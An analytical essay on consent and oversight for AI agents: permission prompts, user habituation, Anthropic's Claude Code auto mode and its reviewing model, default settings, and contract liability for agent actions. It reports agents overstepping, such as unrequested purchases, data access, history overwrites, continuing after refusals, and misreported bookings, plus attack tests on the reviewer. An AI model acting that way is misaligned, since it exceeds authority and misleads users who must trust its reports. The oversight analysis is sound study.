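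Anthropic's 39% rejection rate would be evidence of understanding if users rejected bad plans more often than good ones. The figure doesn't show whether they did, and users rejecting plans at random could produce the same rate. A study by He and colleagues did make that comparison, and its participants could barely tell good plans from bad ones. Claude Code's users may do better, because many are programmers reviewing plans for their own projects. For now, the 39% is good evidence that plan previews let users correct an agent's aims, but weak evidence that they reveal its risks.

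### Eighteen actions in a simulated day

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of prompts and standing rules. In August 2026, 113 Americans who did not work in software supervised an agent through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were part of its assigned tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. In the other seven, it overreached by trying to phone the airport, add travel insurance for $12, buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old work timesheet, post publicly about the trip, and read the user's bank transactions and private messages.

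One group received a prompt for every action. In the second group, a model reviewed the actions first, allowed eight that the tasks required and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the user. People in the third group first wrote standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each type of action, they told the agent to go ahead automatically, ask first or never do it. All three groups saw the same plain descriptions of the actions.

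| | Prompt for every action | Automated review first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent deciding, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |
| All overreach that went ahead | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |

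The people who wrote their own rules let through the most overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. An "ask" rule postpones the decision, so most of the overreach reached them as prompts, and they approved two-thirds of those. The "allow" rules let through another 15 actions, and the "never" rules blocked 31.

The 66.8% approval rate is not quite comparable with the other two because anyone who chose "never" for a kind of action received no prompts about it, which left the more permissive people to answer. But this cannot explain the whole gap. The last row of the table counts every action blocked by a "never" rule as a refusal and every action let through by an "allow" rule as an approval, and the group with standing rules still has an approval rate well above the others.

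Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then put all later recruits into the standing-rules group because it was smaller than the others. Of the 94 people from the random phase who remained in the analysis, only 16 had written rules. Those 16 blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the people who received a prompt for every action. The gap was 20 points in the full sample, so the later recruits did not create it. With so few people in the random phase, though, the true gap could be anywhere from 10 to 40 points. The difference between standing rules and automated review was less certain even in the full sample.

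Yan treats these approvals as a failure of protection, but they could also be consent. If an agent asks whether it may buy a lounge pass and the user says yes, she has authorised the purchase, even though it was not part of the original task. The participants with standing rules received 56 prompts for kinds of overreach they had told Yan beforehand an assistant should never commit, and they approved 24 of them. They may have reconsidered when they saw the details, or approved without much thought. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations, and approving had no real consequences because the money and the messages were imaginary.

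The rules on private information are the hardest to defend as considered choices. None of the day's tasks required the agent to read private data, so "never" would have blocked two cases of overreach without interfering with any task. The participants could not have known that when they wrote the rule, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask". When the agent then asked to read their bank transactions or private messages, they agreed to 32 of the 46 requests.

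People in all three groups reported a high sense of control, with no reliable difference between them, so a company cannot infer from users' feeling of control that its prompts or rules are working. Every "never" rule held, so Yan's results do not show that standing rules are useless. They suggest that people are reluctant to commit themselves in advance, and that a product that offers "ask" as the cautious middle option makes it easy to avoid doing so.

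### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. That alone does not prove they are careless, because if 99 prompts in 100 are harmless, someone who reads each one closely will still approve about 99% of them. Judging their care requires knowing how they respond to the harmful prompts, and Anthropic published a test of this in August 2026.

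A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the prompt for one routine command showed a clearly dangerous command instead. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automated review blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with habituation. They refused six commands that the automated review had allowed, so combining the two checks would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

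Anthropic had a stake in the result. It published the test in a post that announced automated review would become the default for many users and promoted the feature as a way to leave Anthropic's models working for hours. The testers also worked in an environment made for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so some may have understood the command and thought it could do no harm there. A developer whose company's database was at risk would probably read the command more closely. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

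Yan's participants, who did not work in software, refused about 60% of overreaching actions when they were asked about every action. The two experiments differed in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the most likely reasons for the gap are that Yan's participants answered 18 prompts that described actions in everyday words, such as reading private messages, whereas the testers had to recognise danger in a computer command while trying to finish another task.

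### What practitioners say they understand

*Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 115 software practitioners who use agents in their own work, and 73.0% said they fully understood how their agent behaved. The 18 interviewees were more doubtful, and almost half described partial understanding or none. One reported understanding only the agent's output and other "observable things". The survey answers are also hard to reconcile with each other, since 62.6% of respondents said they sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed.

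Of those asked about permission prompts, 47.7% said they read them carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. These answers probably overstate how carefully people read prompts, given how much people overestimated their own reading and understanding in the studies of terms and privacy policies.

Practitioners can also be unsure how an agent interprets a refusal. One interviewee refused several of an agent's requests while it was fixing a program. The agent stopped asking but continued in a different way, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. The study recommends that products let users specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. For example, refusing to let an agent open a password file could mean that it should find the password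 elsewhere or that it should not use the password at all.

The study also warns companies against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because they may only show that the user was tired or in a hurry. In many products, one click on "don't ask again" turns an approval into a standing rule, which can permit much more than it appears to. Anthropic reports that 43% of people who use Claude Code from the command line had rules allowing it to run any program in a language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere, so Anthropic considers these rules practically equivalent to allowing every command. Some users surely knew this, but others may have thought they were approving only the use of one tool, much as Android users misjudged what an app's permissions covered.

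### Where to put the checks

If people stop reading after 50 prompts, an agent should ask less often and choose more carefully when to ask. But if it asks too rarely, more of its work may depend on mistakes the user hasn't caught. For example, if the agent makes a mistake at step two of ten and the user checks only at the end, it will have built eight more steps on that mistake. If the user also checks after step five, it will have built only three by then.

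*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) turns this trade-off into a method for scheduling checks. The method picks the schedule with the lowest expected total time for the user, including time spent checking, finding mistakes and waiting for the agent to redo work. Less reliable steps get checks sooner. In one five-step example, the first two steps are 70% reliable and the others 85–90%. A user who has just checked the first step should check again after both the second and third steps, but can then wait until the fifth.

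The researchers tested the method with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with scheduled checks, compared with 265 when people checked only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the scheduled checks. The checks shortened tasks by about 29% when the agent made a mistake early and by 2% when it made one in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

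Checks placed to save time may not be in the right places to obtain consent. The method assumes that the agent can redo a wrong step, which is true of filling a shopping basket but not of sending an email. It would schedule a check after a step that often fails harmlessly, but might not schedule one for a step that almost never fails but could empty a savings account. Zhou and colleagues recognise this and suggest including factors such as money and risk in the calculation, and requiring checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. For the flight to Lisbon, that would mean at least one check immediately before payment.

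What the user sees at a check also matters. When the researchers first watched eight people use real agents, the most common error was that what an agent said it had done didn't match what it did. One agent reported setting a trip's start date to 4 July when it had selected 9 July. A user who approved the agent's description would have agreed to the wrong start date through no fault of her own, so a check should show her the booking page.

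Yan proposes that products help users write rules by previewing the actions each rule would cover and estimating how many prompts an "ask" rule would produce. For actions that can be undone, an agent could announce its next step and proceed after a short countdown unless the user cancels. Yan would also have the agent learn from repeated decisions. If a user keeps approving messages to her sister, the agent could suggest a rule that allows those messages but still requires approval for messages to anyone else. The practitioner study's warning about tired clicks applies here, since the agent may be learning from approvals the user gave without much thought. Yan would require the user to confirm the suggested rule, which helps if she reads it more carefully than she read the prompts. She might, since the agent would ask her once and the rule would name only one person.

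### Whether automated review carries out consent or replaces it

Anthropic's test suggests that a second model catches obviously dangerous commands much better than most people do. That makes automated review a good safeguard, but it does not settle whether users have consented to the actions the model approves.

Automated review of an agent's actions can arguably carry out consent the user has already given, provided the reviewing model interprets the user's wishes correctly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewing model compares the user's messages with the agent's proposed actions. It does not see the agent's own explanations, so they cannot influence its decision. It is meant to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a user's request to "clean up my branches", meaning old versions of a program,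 would not authorise deleting a whole batch. Agency law similarly requires a human agent to act on a reasonable reading of the principal's wishes.

Anthropic tested an early version of the reviewing model on 52 real cases in which Claude, trying to be helpful, had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The model let 17% of these actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. In one case, a user asked the agent to tidy up a proposed change to a program, and the model treated this as permission to overwrite the program's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The company says that automated review is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

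The 52 cases are few, and Anthropic has since improved the reviewing model, but they show why its 89% success rate on dangerous commands may not carry over to questions of consent. Hardly anyone wants an agent to send their passwords to a stranger, so a model can block that without any information about the user. But users differ on whether they would join an airline's discount club, and if a user's messages don't settle it, the reviewing model can only guess. An approval based on a guess replaces the user's consent, even if she would have said yes.

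A user could also consent to automated review guessing what her instructions mean, much as people let accountants approve expenses for them and biobank donors let a committee decide which studies may use their samples. She would have done so if she chose automated review knowing roughly what it misses and kept decisions such as payments for herself. It is harder to say that a user has consented if she has automated review because the company switched it on.

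## Who decides when an autonomy setting is on by default

A user who leaves an autonomy setting unchanged may have thought about it and agreed, or may not know it exists. The company sees the same behaviour in both cases. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision by its developer. For people who never open the settings, the developer makes that decision alone.

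### Why people keep the default

People often keep a default setting because changing it takes effort and they put off small chores. They may also read the default as advice, assuming that the company picked it because it suits most customers. Others don't notice that they have a choice. The reason matters for consent, because a user who keeps a default out of trust in the company's judgement has made a decision of sorts, while one who has never heard of the setting has not.

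Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically in 1998. Employees were free to join or leave before and after the change. By mid-1999, 49% of those hired in the year before the change were in the plan, compared with 86% of those hired afterwards, even though the earlier group had more time to join. Many of the later group also kept the contribution rate and low-risk fund the company picked for them, a combination few earlier employees had chosen.

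*Do Defaults Save Lives?* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2003) compares consent to organ donation under different defaults. In Germany, where people had to sign up as donors, 12% had done so. In Austria, where everyone counted as a donor unless they objected, the figure was 99.98%, which includes people who had never thought about it. Johnson and Goldstein also asked 161 Americans online whether they would be donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% agreed, and when it was to donate, 82% did. When people had to choose without a default, 79% agreed, so in this case the opt-out default came close to what people chose for themselves.

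Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 studies of defaults and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. With an effect that size, if 35% of people would opt in to something, roughly 65% would keep it when it was the default. The effect varied a lot between studies and was larger when people took the default as a recommendation or as the status quo.

That average may be too high, because striking results are easier to publish. Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 studies of "nudges", changes in how choices are presented, and found an average effect of 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected the same data for publication bias and got 0.04, which would raise 35% to only about 37%. But most nudges are not defaults, and the corrected evidence for the group that includes defaults was inconclusive. Publication bias may explain why the retirement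 plan became famous, but it doesn't explain why employees behaved so differently after the change. Defaults clearly can have large effects, but a particular default may not.

### How Claude Code stopped asking first

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default before it changed a file or ran a command. On 24 March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called this default "purposefully conservative" and introduced auto mode, which uses automated review. Auto mode began as a preview that Team plan customers had to turn on themselves, and Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments, where a mistake could do little damage. From 10 July, all users could choose it.

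On 7 August, Anthropic announced that in a week, auto mode would become the default for new sessions on several plans. The effect on each user depended on whether she, or someone with authority over her settings, had already set a mode.

| Who | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Users on the Pro, Max and Team plans who had never set a default mode | Switched their new sessions to auto mode and showed a notice in the product |
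| Users on these plans who had set a different default | Left it in place, though some would get a single prompt asking whether to switch |
| Team members whose administrator had set the mode | Changed nothing |
| Enterprise customers and those using Claude through the API or cloud providers | Kept auto mode optional for the time being |

A user can leave auto mode by pressing Shift+Tab in the command-line version or choosing another mode from a menu in the desktop app. Administrators can fix the mode for a whole organisation or disable auto mode. On 22 October Anthropic said it would extend the default the following week to new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their default.

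Anthropic therefore respected users' explicit choices. The users it switched without asking were those whose wishes it knew least about. Some had probably never looked at the setting, but others may have liked the prompts and had no reason to select the default by hand.

The new auto mode is stricter in one respect for users whose standing rules let the agent run almost anything, such as permission to run any Python program. It suspends those rules until the user leaves the mode. If the review blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

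### Whether the old default still protected anyone

Anthropic mainly argues that asking users for approval first had stopped working. A quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks turned off, and Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Most of the 1,053 paid testers in its experiment approved a dangerous command. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) makes the same general point, that an agent's real autonomy is higher than its setting indicates if a person's approval is a formality. Auto mode adds a check for someone who approves everything and so effectively had none.

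The people who started sessions with the checks off had already left the default, so a new default doesn't by itself change their settings. It mainly affects people who were still answering prompts. Anthropic can reasonably hope that new users will no longer get tired of prompts and turn all the checks off, but the 25% figure doesn't test that prediction.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the automated review by inserting artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic used the results to improve the review, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary work could be quite different.

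Anthropic employees told Simon Willison that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode, which suggests that staff trust it. But auto mode is the default there too, so this is weaker evidence of what they would choose than if they had to turn it on themselves.

### What the flagged sessions show

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, some manually approved and others run in auto mode. Its safety systems had flagged all of these sessions for review, and the accounts involved had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions.

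These are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not measure how often harm occurs across all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag 1,000 of every 100,000 manually approved sessions. At Anthropic's rates, 63 of those flagged sessions would be harmful. If the systems also flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, 24 would be harmful, but if they flagged 3,000, 72 would be. Auto mode would therefore have the higher rate of harmful flagged sessions if its sessions were flagged more than about 2.6 times as often, and Anthropic does not give the flagging rates. The comparison also excludes harm in sessions that the systems did not flag.

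The users in the two groups may also have differed. Auto mode was still optional, and those who chose it may have been more skilled, or may have followed Anthropic's advice to use it only where mistakes could do little damage. The people Anthropic switched to it in August had not chosen it. On the other hand, if auto-mode sessions were longer, the agent had more opportunities to do harm in each, which would make the lower rate more impressive.

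The flagged sessions, together with the experiment on testers, are decent evidence that auto mode is no more dangerous than manual approval as most people use it. They are poor evidence that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half. Neither the sessions nor the experiment shows that a user who reads every prompt carefully would be safer in auto mode, because Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval by a typical user.

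### What people choose with experience

If experienced users chose to give their agents more freedom, that would suggest the new default matches what people come to want. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default, found such a trend. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with 750 sessions.

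Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn runs from a user's message until the agent stops. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. It concludes that requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

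The interruptions fit that account, but they are not clear evidence that users were watching for danger. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An agent that works without approvals may also do more in each turn, which gives the user more occasions to interrupt.

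It is also unclear how much people changed. The study covered users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by its publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted more autonomy from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that the old default pushed new users towards approving actions one by one, and that part of the trend may come from people adjusting the product to preferences they already had.

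More than half of experienced users' sessions kept some manual approval, so either the default still influenced these users or many of them wanted it. Other research suggests that users differ in what they want. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), which surveyed 448 developers, found that those with more experience of AI and more tolerance for risk accepted more autonomy, while years of building software made no clear difference. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), the autonomy that developers reported giving their agents varied much more between developers than between activities. A single default will therefore suit some people badly even if they all do the same work.

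### Apple and Microsoft

In October 2026 Apple announced stricter controls on Full Disk Access, a Mac permission that lets an app get past most of the protections on a user's private data. Apple intended the permission for programs such as backup software, but AI agents now use it too. *macOS 27.3 Dev-Beta 2* (Bergmann, 2026) describes agents such as Meta's Muse searching documents, emails, messages and photos, editing files and controlling other programs. *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Apple's aim that people should "clearly understand these risks before granting such access".

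*Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) describes the controls in a November test version. When a user adds an app, the preselected button lets her choose particular folders. To grant full access, she has to click a button labelled "Bypass System Protections", confirm each type of data separately, turn the access on and enter her password. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) reports that, when an app controls other apps, she will be able to allow it access to Mail, for example, without also allowing access to Messages.

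The list of data types could teach a user something that a single switch would not. The extra clicks may matter less, since most Firefox users in Akhawe and Felt's study who began clicking past a certificate warning finished doing so. Choosing folders also requires the user to know which ones the agent needs. Tsai complained that apps had no way to tell the system which folders they needed, and that Apple advised unsure users to ask the developer. According to Pandey (2026), in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*, a later test version partly addresses his complaint by letting apps request particular sensitive folders.

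Apple and Anthropic both observed that people click "allow" without understanding what they are allowing, but Apple responded by adding steps and Anthropic by removing them. The difference makes more sense given how often their users have to decide. A Mac user decides about full access perhaps once per app, so Apple can ask for a minute of her attention, while Claude Code's users could face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day.

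Apple and Anthropic also treated existing users differently. Apple leaves existing Mac permissions in force, so someone who gave an agent full access last year without understanding it will not have to reconsider. This avoids breaking their software, but the change does not reach the people whose misunderstanding Apple set out to correct.

Sometimes an administrator or employer decides, rather than the user or the developer. An off-by-default setting therefore protects only the person who controls it. Microsoft's experimental agent features are off by default, but one administrator can turn them on for a whole household. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

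### Whether a safer default needs consent

A company has to choose some default, and users did not consent to Anthropic's earlier ask-first default either. If auto mode protects most people better, Anthropic can compare it to a security update, which companies often install without asking. A user who dislikes auto mode can switch out of it with a keystroke. Some agents offer less control. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that with five of 30 agents, users could not easily intervene once they had sent a request.

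The comparison with a security update is incomplete because auto mode changes who decides as well as the level of risk. The user used to be asked about an action, but now a model predicts whether she wanted it. A patient might similarly be safer if the hospital chose her treatment, but the choice would not be hers. Careful users may also be worse off under auto mode, and the company can't tell which users are careful from who has kept the default setting.

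Safety is a good enough reason to change users' settings for them, provided they can easily switch back, but their silence after the change is not consent. A company that changes a setting because it can't rely on users to make the decision should not later cite that setting as evidence that they chose to accept the remaining risk.

Anthropic could have asked every user to choose whether to turn the setting on. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009), a paper on retirement savings, concludes that requiring a choice works best when people want very different things and tend to procrastinate, while a default works better when they know too little to choose well. Programmers seem suited to a required choice because they differ widely in how much autonomy they want and can mostly understand the question. The case for a default is stronger for the wider public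 that uses Claude's other apps. However, the data Anthropic published in August came only from Claude Code, so there is less evidence that this default is good for the users who most need a good one.

To find out what users want, a company could copy Johnson and Goldstein's experiment and ask a random sample to pick a mode, with nothing preselected, before switching everyone else to auto mode. If 80% chose auto mode, the default would match most users' wishes. If 40% did, the company could justify the default only by claiming to know better than its users.

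A company that switches users to a more autonomous mode should notify them before their first session in it, not just in a blog post a week earlier. The notice should explain what has changed: "Claude will no longer ask before most actions. A second model will decide instead. In our test it missed about one dangerous command in nine. Press Shift+Tab if you want to approve actions yourself." If the notice had two buttons of equal size, one for each mode, users could choose as quickly as they could click "Got it", and the company would have a record of their choice.

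## Whether the law holds users to terms on agent actions

If a user complained about what her agent did, the company would rely first on its terms, which usually make the user responsible. It would have to show that she had entered into a contract with it and persuade a court to enforce that term. A record that she chose the agent's mode could also help the company.

### What the terms ask of users

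OpenAI calls its personal agents "dots". The 13 November version of its *Service terms* (2026) tells users, "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." Users must also set appropriate limits, review what the agents do and promptly report payment errors to the bank or payment provider. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, dates these duties to 30 September.

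Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for "all Actions", meaning what Claude does on their behalf based on their inputs, and warn that these may not "operate as you intended". ConductAtlas found the version of 8 October 2025 still in force on 21 October 2026. Microsoft (2025) makes users of its Copilot assistant "solely responsible" for actions they request. The same terms describe Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only", but Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer* reports that the company now calls this language outdated. A December 2025 version of Google's *Gemini Enterprise* terms makes business customers solely responsible for supervising agents and for "all actions they perform".

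The terms also limit what the company will pay, and some require the user to indemnify it, meaning she must cover its costs if other people make claims over her use of the product. The table compares the terms for American consumers, including OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of version | 1 January 2026; agent clause from the 13 November 2026 version | 8 October 2025 | 24 October 2025 |
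| Most the company will pay a user | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is more | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is more | No figure in the Copilot terms |
| Must consumers indemnify it? | No, only businesses | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a user has paid $20 a month for over a year when an agent's mistake costs her $3,000. The most she could recover is $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. She might get less. Anthropic's terms also exclude liability for direct losses, so the $120 limit would matter only if a court rejected that exclusion. OpenAI's terms exclude liability for lost data, so a user whose agent deleted her mail might get nothing.

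A user who dislikes these terms will struggle to find better ones. The Loyal Agents project compared the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. All four left most of the risk with the user, and paying for a consumer subscription made no material difference.

Europeans get more protection from the same companies. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* promise reasonable skill and care, accept responsibility for reasonably foreseeable losses and apply the $100 cap only to business use. OpenAI has publicly warned that attackers may trick agents into making payments, so it would struggle to call such a loss unforeseeable. The version of Anthropic's European terms effective 28 September 2025 keeps the clause on actions and a cap of €100 or six months' fees, though the cap does not apply where the law forbids one.

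### Notice and assent

American courts have developed a test for online contracts mainly in disputes over arbitration clauses, which send a customer's claim to a private arbitrator instead of a court. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people had clicked a button to download a free program, and the only mention of licence terms was further down the page, visible only if they scrolled. The federal appeals court in New York held that they had not agreed to the terms. In *Meyer v. Uber* (2017), the same court enforced Uber's terms against a customer who had registered through its app. The registration screen was uncluttered, with a notice just below the button that creating an account meant agreeing to the linked terms.

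In *Berman v. Freedom Financial* (2022), the federal appeals court for the western states held that online terms bind a user who doesn't actually know about them only if the website gives reasonably conspicuous notice of them and she does something that unambiguously shows her assent. The websites in *Berman* failed both requirements because the notice was in tiny grey type and they didn't tell users that clicking "continue" meant agreeing to the terms.

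The same court applied the test strictly in *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), a case about a fitness class subscription. One of ClassPass's screens told the customer that she agreed to the terms by "signing up", but the button on that screen was labelled "Continue". Two of the three judges held that she had not unambiguously agreed to the terms.

Companies that sell agents can pass this test with a visible link and a button marked "I agree to the terms". The test is harder to pass when they change the terms later. Someone who joined ChatGPT in 2023 could not have agreed then to a clause that OpenAI added in September 2026. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that a telephone company could not bind an existing customer merely by posting new terms on its website, because customers have no duty to keep checking for changes. OpenAI promises 30 days' notice, by email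 or in the product, of changes that materially harm users. To enforce the new clause against an existing user, OpenAI would probably have to show that the user received this notice.

### When the agent clicks for the user

Agents also enter into contracts with other businesses. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Proskauer, describes a hypothetical user who asks for running shoes under $100 and whose agent buys a pair from Britain for £250. She may owe the shop £250 and then want the agent's developer to reimburse her. The main American statutes on automated contracts deal only with her dispute with the shop, not her separate dispute with the developer.

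The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, programs can form a contract even if nobody "was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 likewise stops courts from rejecting a contract solely because a program helped to make it, provided that the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN does not explain when an action is attributable, but UETA's official comments say that the user of a tool is generally responsible for its results because the tool "has no independent volition of its own". They trace the intention behind a contract to the "programming and use of the machine".

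This reasoning suits a program that reorders printer paper whenever stocks fall below ten boxes, because somebody has decided in advance when it should buy. Singapore's highest court relied on similar reasoning in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program sold at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange argued that the sales were void because of a mistake. Since a deterministic program only carries out its instructions, the court looked at what the programmer knew and intended when he wrote it, and let the sales stand. There was no comparable decision behind the shoe purchase, because the user had ruled out a £250 pair and the developer didn't know she existed.

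The law firm Proskauer thinks the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) makes users responsible by default for what their agents do. But it points out that the Act's comments seem to assume that a machine's programmers and its users want the same thing, whereas a developer could design an agent to favour a partner shop. Mark Khater of the University of Cambridge, interviewed in Barry's *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print*, objects to treating agents as tools at all. He argues that companies wrote their disclaimers for software whose operator controls what it produces, and that agentic AI "breaks that logic entirely".

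Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, thinks Europe's ordinary rules on representation can handle agents. Under those rules, the agent binds its user only within the authority she gave it, so she would not have to pay for the £250 shoes. An exception, apparent authority, applies when a shop reasonably believed the agent was allowed to make the purchase. It could cover most cases, because the shop sees a logged-in customer with a valid card and doesn't know about her $100 limit. Rida suggests that Europe's planned digital identity wallet could help by carrying a certificate of how much an agent may spend. A shop that could have checked the certificate would find it harder to claim it had been misled.

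UETA lets a person undo an error she makes while dealing with another party's program if the program gave her no chance to correct it. This rule fits the shoe example poorly because the user's own agent made the error. The statutes provide a workable way to decide whether the shop has made a sale. But as Proskauer notes, UETA leaves the ordinary rules of contract law unchanged, so the statutes don't settle whether the developer should reimburse the user.

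Agents also complicate the test of conspicuous notice. Judges in *Specht* and *Berman* asked what a reasonable person would have seen on the screen, but an agent can read tiny grey type as easily as a headline. If a court treated everything an agent read as notice to its user, she could be bound by terms that would not have bound her had she visited the site herself. Rida argues that European consumer law should keep a human benchmark even when a consumer has an AI assistant. That seems right for notice too, since an agent's reading of the page does not make its user better informed.

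### Whether the clause covers an unrequested purchase

Before deciding whether a term is fair, a court must decide what it means. Microsoft defines Copilot's actions as tasks it carries out "on your behalf at your request", so a user could argue that the clause doesn't cover a purchase she never requested. OpenAI's clause covers transactions made "on your behalf", which could mean any purchase charged to the user's card or only those she authorised. Courts often read ambiguous standard terms against the company that wrote them, and European law requires this in disputes between a consumer and a business. The argument is weaker against Anthropic's clause because the company warns that actions may not go as the user intended.

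The American retailer Target has tried to settle in its terms whether a customer has authorised an AI agent's purchase. Tech Newsday's *Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant* (2026) reports that the terms, introduced on 22 March, treat any order by Target's planned shopping assistant as authorised by the customer, even if the assistant makes a mistake. Attack of the Fanboy's *Target’s new AI policy delivers a blow to shoppers* gives the example of a shirt in the wrong size. The terms would make the customer pay for that shirt even though they did not ask for it.

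### Whether a court would enforce it

An American user could argue that the clause is unconscionable. Courts usually look for unfairness both in how the parties made the contract (for example, through surprise or a lack of choice) and in what it requires. Under California law, which governs OpenAI's American terms, a court needs less evidence of one kind of unfairness if there is more of the other.

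The user has a reasonable case on the first point, because she could not negotiate and the main competitors offer similar terms. The second is harder to argue, because a judge might think it fair that she pays for the shoes if she could have told the agent to ask before every purchase and chose not to. Her case is stronger if she set a $100 spending limit in the product and the agent exceeded it, because OpenAI's terms ask users to set appropriate limits and she did.

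The European Union's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 gives consumers a better chance of escaping such terms. A standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between her rights and the company's, to her detriment. In *Aziz* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice told national courts to compare her position under the term with her position under national law without it, and to ask whether a company dealing fairly could reasonably assume that she would have accepted the term in individual negotiations.

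If Rida is right about the ordinary European rules, a clause that charges a user for purchases beyond her agent's authority leaves her worse off than she would be without it. In negotiations, she might well have agreed to pay for whatever the agent bought within her limit, but probably not for purchases above it. A court would therefore have good grounds to call the clause unfair. Under the Court of Justice's case law, the court could not then replace the clause with a milder version, so a company that claims too much may lose the whole clause.

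*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) applies the directive to the terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot. All six make users solely responsible for what the models produce and promise nothing about quality. The paper calls such terms potentially unfair because users cannot see or control how the model works and can only change their inputs. It covers outputs, not agents' actions. A company could argue that users have more control over an agent because they can cap its spending or require approval, but that argument fails if the agent ignores the cap.

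Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 uses the same test of fairness. It also prevents a company from excluding its duty to perform a service with reasonable care and skill, or from capping compensation for a breach of that duty below the price paid. A cap of 12 months' fees might meet that minimum for a user who had subscribed for a year, but it would still have to be fair. If reasonable care could not have prevented the agent's mistake, the user has no claim under this duty.

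Consumers in the EU and Britain usually have 14 days to return goods they bought online, for any reason, so the user could send the shoes back without resolving the dispute. The right does not cover flights or hotel rooms booked for particular dates. Product liability and payment rules that override contracts would seldom help her with an agent's mistaken purchase.

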